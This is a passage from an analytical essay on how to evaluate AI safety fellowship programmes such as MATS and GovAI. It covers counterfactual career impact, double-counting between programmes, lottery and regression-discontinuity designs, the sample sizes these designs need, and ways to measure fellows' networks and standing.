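A MATS staff member replied to the audit that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, even if they would have arrived eventually. This is a reasonable goal, but it changes the cost of each added year of work. Suppose the gap between 80 fellows and 60 rejected applicants closes after three years, and the 20 people arrived 18 months early on average. The programme has then added 30 years of work for $5 million, or about $167,000 a year. If the 20 would never have come, and each stays for ten years, it has added 200 years at $25,000 a year. The difference matters less to a funder who expects the decisive choices about AI to be made within three years.

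There is little evidence on how much time programmes save. In the 2024 survey, 10 per cent of MATS alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14 per cent said by one to six months. A programme could measure its effect on careers by recording when each fellow and rejected applicant started their first job in the field.

Another defence is that a few exceptional people produce most of the value. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good thought that the best three of 15 participants often achieve more than the other 12 combined. A comparison of borderline applicants would leave those three out. But exceptional people are also the most likely to succeed without help. If an exceptional fellow would achieve 100 units with a fellowship and 95 without it, the fellowship adds 5. If a borderline fellow would achieve 10 with it and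 2 without it, the fellowship adds 8.

This defence needs evidence that the stars themselves depended on the programme. MATS has one striking testimonial, that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". But Arb Research also lists Apollo among the projects that brought together people from AI Safety Camp. Both programmes may have been necessary, but a funder who added up their separate claims would count Apollo twice. The funder would count Nadia three times if she took a course, attended a bootcamp and completed a fellowship, and each programme reported her as a new governance researcher.

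Fellowships also save employers time on screening. In the earlier example, ten organisations that relied on one fellowship's screening saved 567 hours. If a reviewer's time is worth $200 an hour, that is about $113,000, or 2 per cent of a $5 million budget. The employers may also choose better people, which could be worth more, but a programme could provide that service just by running the selection and publishing a shortlist. A placement rate leaves out the benefit of screening, but that benefit alone is unlikely to justify the cost of three months' stipends.

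### What the funders know

The same MATS staff member said that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact but never shared them. Hazell, then a grantmaker there, wrote in 2025 that the return on talent programmes had surprised him when he examined the numbers, which he didn't publish. He argued that a three-month fellowship costs little and can change a career, as one had for him, and that former fellows go on to train others.

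Coefficient Giving may have good evidence, and its staff probably know more about AI safety than an outside evaluator would. But outsiders cannot check whether they compared fellows with similar people who did not get a place or relied on the surveys that MATS has published. Coefficient Giving has noted that its applicants monitor outcomes in very different ways, and was considering an internal project to set clearer standards. It could publish its methods and totals for large grants without revealing details of anyone's career.

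An evaluator can find out whether rejected applicants got the same jobs as participants without judging whether the programme benefits the world. MATS's defender objected that outsiders would struggle to judge whether a piece of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, which is a serious problem for any evaluation that tries to measure that benefit. In the comments on Hazell's post, Holly Elmore argued that training people who then join AI companies could even do net harm.

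### Whether a lottery would waste supervisors' time

The most reliable way to measure a programme's effect is to choose among good applicants at random. MATS's defender objected that its mentors are unpaid volunteers who pick their own fellows and want only the best. If a lottery gave them weaker ones, they might leave, and good mentors seem harder to replace than good fellows.

This is a strong objection to a lottery among all applicants, but a weak one to a lottery among those near the cut-off. In the earlier example, the programme admits 30 of 1,000 applicants, and scores have a correlation of 0.4 with later performance. It could admit the top 20 as usual and draw the last ten at random from the next 20. On average, those ten would perform only about 0.03 standard deviations worse than the ten it would otherwise have picked. Before the draw, mentors could remove anyone they didn't want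 to supervise.

Evaluators in other fields have run randomised trials of similar help. *Effective and scalable programs to facilitate labor market transitions for women* (Athey and Palikot, 2022), which is listed in a public registry of randomised trials, studies programmes that help Polish women into technology jobs. One of them pairs participants with senior women in the industry for four months of individual sessions. *Bridging Skills and Employment*, a review of training in digital skills, found 26 rigorous evaluations, 15 of them published in 2024 or later. That is a small number for a large industry, but AI safety has no such studies, and the existence of these makes that harder to excuse.

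A lottery still seems unfair to an applicant who loses by chance. Programmes could reduce the unfairness by announcing the rules in advance and certifying that the losers had qualified. The difference between applicants ranked 28th and 33rd is already mostly luck, and a lottery would make that explicit.

### Comparing people on either side of the line

Programmes that don't want a lottery could use data they already have. The audit recommended regression discontinuity, the method that Jacob and Lefgren applied to medical research grants. An evaluator plots each applicant's score against a later outcome, such as whether they worked full-time in the field after 18 months. Higher scorers will usually do better, so the line slopes upwards. If the line also jumps at the admission threshold, the size of the jump is an estimate of the programme's effect on people who only just got in.

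At MATS, supervisors make the final choice, so the evaluator would have to allow for exceptions to the threshold. Suppose crossing the threshold raises an applicant's chance of admission from 20 to 70 per cent and their chance of later working in the field by 10 percentage points. Only half the applicants near the threshold were admitted because they crossed it, so admission raised those applicants' chance of working in the field by about 20 points (10 ÷ 0.5). Reviewers must also score consistently, and a seven may mean different things when panels change from year to year.

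Many rejected applicants try again or apply elsewhere. If half of those who narrowly missed a place join another good programme, the comparison measures how much better one fellowship is than another, so a small gap would not prove that fellowships in general are useless. An evaluator could instead pool the records of many programmes and compare people who got into at least one with people who got into none, though a person's chance of getting into at least one depends on more than one admission threshold.

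Rejection can also discourage people from entering the field, which makes the comparison overstate a programme's effect. If five of the 100 near-misses gave up because a programme turned them down, 65 of them would have entered the field without the programme. The true effect would then be 15 people, rather than the 20 estimated from the comparison. Some of the early-career grant studies suggest that this happens, since people who narrowly missed a grant were less likely to apply again.

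Applicants gave their data so that a programme could choose fellows. The programme would need their consent or another legal basis to use that data to study their careers. For future years, it could add a consent box to the application form. It should also publish its plan before anyone looks at the outcomes, because otherwise it could run the analysis privately and release it only if the result was flattering. Someone who doesn't know which applicants were admitted should classify each person's job.

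None of these designs measures displacement, because rejected applicants can't say whom an employer would have hired. A programme could find out by asking each hiring manager who else was in the final round and what the manager would have done if the fellow hadn't applied. 80,000 Hours came close to this when it reported that 15 of its headhunting placements went to people the employer had not otherwise been considering.

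### How many people a study needs

Small cohorts make all of this harder. The table gives the number of people needed on each side for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference, using the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The last column assumes that scores are spread evenly around the cut-off. Regression discontinuity then needs about four times as many people as a simple comparison, because everyone above the cut-off has a higher score as well as a place, and the evaluator has to separate the effect of the place from that of the score.

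| Share working in the field, fellows against near-misses | Simple comparison, per group | Regression discontinuity, per group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% against 60% | About 80 | About 320 |
| 80% against 70% | About 290 | About 1,160 |

MATS made 126 offers for summer 2026 and put 63 ranked applicants on a waiting list. If few of the 63 later got a place, the cohort is about large enough for a simple comparison of the two groups to detect a 20-point difference. The governance tracks alone are far too small for this, with at most 37 people offered places and 18 on the waiting list. GovAI had between 74 and 81 participants in 2025, which is nearly enough for the same comparison if it also traced an equal number of applicants who narrowly missed a place.

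With 80 people in each group, the study would miss a 10-percentage-point effect about two times out of three, and a careless reader would conclude that the programme doesn't work. Detecting an effect of that size would take several years of data from one programme or a joint study by several. This would be worth the effort, because a 10-point effect on 100 fellows changes the outcome for ten people. A lottery for ten places a year would take eight years just to produce 80 winners.

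A sensible first step is to compare the lowest-scoring fellows with the highest-scoring rejected applicants. This slightly favours the programme because the fellows had better scores, but the bias should be small near the threshold. If the comparison still showed no difference, funders would have good reason to worry.

### Measuring connections and standing

A governance fellow who returned to her old ministry after three months would count as a failure in most placement statistics, even if she brought back 20 new contacts and a reputation for understanding AI chips. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes its fellowships as a chance to deepen one's understanding, connect with a network of experts and build a professional profile, and a placement rate doesn't directly measure any of these.

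Some programmes have counted the connections their participants made. In the 2024 survey, 63 per cent of alumni said they had met a research collaborator at MATS, while 15 per cent had made none of the listed kinds of connection. The typical respondent to Arb Research's survey had been in touch with five other AI Safety Camp members afterwards. But neither programme asked rejected applicants, who may have met just as many people at a university or in another fellowship.

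A better measure would be to ask fellows and near-miss applicants the same questions when they apply and again 18 months later: whom they have written with, who would comment on a draft within a week, and which officials they could call. The programme could then see whether its fellows had gained more ties than the near-misses, and whether those ties reached other professions or stayed within the cohort. The evaluator should also check how many pairs of people would lose touch if one well-connected person left, as in the invented network of Ana, Mira and the engineers.

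Authority is rarer and takes longer to build, so counting its most visible signs would require a very large study. If 5 per cent of fellows and 2 per cent of near-misses ever testified to a parliament, an evaluator would need nearly 600 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Requests for advice are more common. Every year or two, an outside researcher could ask a few hundred officials whom they would call about AI audits or chip exports, and count how often the officials named fellows and near-misses.

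The researcher would also have to ask how the officials had heard of each person. If an official met Nadia at a fellowship event, that would be evidence that the programme gave her standing, but if the official knew her from ten years of trade negotiations, it would not. The researcher would need other evidence to judge whether her advice is good.
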